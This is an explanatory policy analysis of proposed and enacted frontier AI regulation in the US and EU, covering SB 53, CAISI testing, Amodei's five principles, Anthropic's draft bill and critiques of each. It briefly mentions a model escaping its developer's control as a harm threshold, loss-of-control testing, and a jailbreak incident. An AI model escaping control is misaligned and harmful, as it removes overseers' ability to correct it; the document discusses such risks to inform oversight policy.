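Anthropic backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as transparency bills. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, large developers test their own models, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to approve a release.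 New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

A company that publishes a framework doesn't necessarily use it to make decisions. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for themselves.

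The federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It can test open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 at any time, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, and it can't block a release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary access for federal agencies without creating a binding review, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

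The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards embedded evaluators throughout the industry. But nobody can enforce the accord if a signatory releases a model against its auditor's advice.

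The federal government has other ways to pressure a developer, such as the export controls it imposed after the Fable 5 jailbreak. Neither the companies nor the public could have predicted that decision from a published test standard, because they had none.

### Amodei's proposal and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 Amodei argued that Trump's executive order should have made testing mandatory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His essay of 30 November goes further, and would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account of its five principles:

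- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
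- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the period.
- The law would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei leaves an agency such as CAISI to set the thresholds and doesn't propose any himself. This is sensible, because AISI's experience suggests that a fixed test score would soon be out of date. But to block a training run, the agency would have to rely on the same forecasts and mid-training tests as the 2023 framework.

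Anthropic had already sent members of Congress a narrower draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as early and private. The government could block only models that could foreseeably cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or gravely injure over 50 people, in the near future. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

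A simulated attack alone could not meet that standard. The department would also need an argument, like those in safety cases, linking the takeover of a test network to a billion dollars of damage to real companies. If a model helped criminals carry out 100 more successful attacks a year, each causing $20 million in damage, the expected damage would be $2 billion a year, but a judge might reasonably doubt both the number of attacks and the damage from each.

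The draft and the essay also seem to differ on state law. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the essay, Amodei wants federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further "in most areas". The two may be compatible if the overridden rules fall outside those areas, but those rules are central to what the states have tried to do.

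A bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would license private organisations to verify the most powerful models against a government standard. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article in favour of the bill, verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

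| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer and outside evaluators | AI Office | Developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Public sees summaries | Developer |
| White House accord | Developer and external auditor | Company and its auditor | Developer |
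| CAISI testing | CAISI | Federal government and developer; sometimes the public | Developer |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Licensed private verifiers | CAISI | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer and registered evaluators | Commerce Department; public gets reports | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Amodei's November proposal | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Regulators | Regulators, who could also block training and internal use |

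### Who would control the regulators?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining how to keep them in check. He also expects established companies to write rules that suit firms with large legal teams and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The proposals partly address the worry about newcomers. The framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A start-up below those limits would have no new costs. But Anthropic is still a large company drafting rules for its own industry, and mandatory tests would burden a company that already tests its models thoroughly less than its rivals. As Tech Jack Solutions notes,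 a proposal can serve both safety and its author's commercial interests. Congress should therefore judge the rules on their effects and have people other than the developers set the tests.

Requiring a judge's approval protects well against officials who abuse their power, but it takes time. The delay would matter most for an open-weight model, because a court order issued a day after release can't undo the downloads. A law could therefore require the developer to submit its evaluation results some weeks before release, and allow a court to impose a short delay while it hears the case.

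### Would the rules help China?

Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can regulate its own companies and still keep its lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres and protecting models from theft. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills on export controls, so his argument depends partly on laws that don't exist yet.

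The harm from a delay also depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI. A 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of that. The actual loss should be smaller, because the company could still sell the new model and continue its research with older ones, but the wait would recur with every major advance. AISI estimates a shorter gap of four to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity, so the same wait would take up more of it.

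Mandatory tests alone would take much less time. The leading companies already have outsiders test their models before release, and a law would mainly affect companies that skip the tests or ignore the results. Mathur reports that Amodei argued a single company's failure could endanger the public even if most developers followed the standards.

### Can officials judge the tests?

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. These staff have to supervise companies with thousands of employees. A regulator that learns about incidents from newspapers will struggle to challenge a developer's risk assessment. Virkkunen said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, which makes supervision harder.

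The Washington Examiner article argues that private verifiers should do the work because the necessary tests don't exist yet. The lack of tests is less of a problem in cybersecurity than in other fields. AISI built Zero Energy with an outside company's help, so a government can acquire the skill if it pays for it. Private verifiers could add capacity, but they will have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. AISI's accident with internet access shows that officials who run dangerous tests need supervision too.

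Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but doubts that it would constrain companies. The major companies already test their models, and he can't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't game. A law could reduce this problem by specifying the consequence of each result before anyone runs the test. The EU's Code partly does this by making developers set their risk tiers in advance, but companies could still choose convenient tiers unless an agency set them.

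Others consider Amodei's plan far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Even under a ban, someone would have to test whether a model was superintelligent.

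Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. This could change in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.
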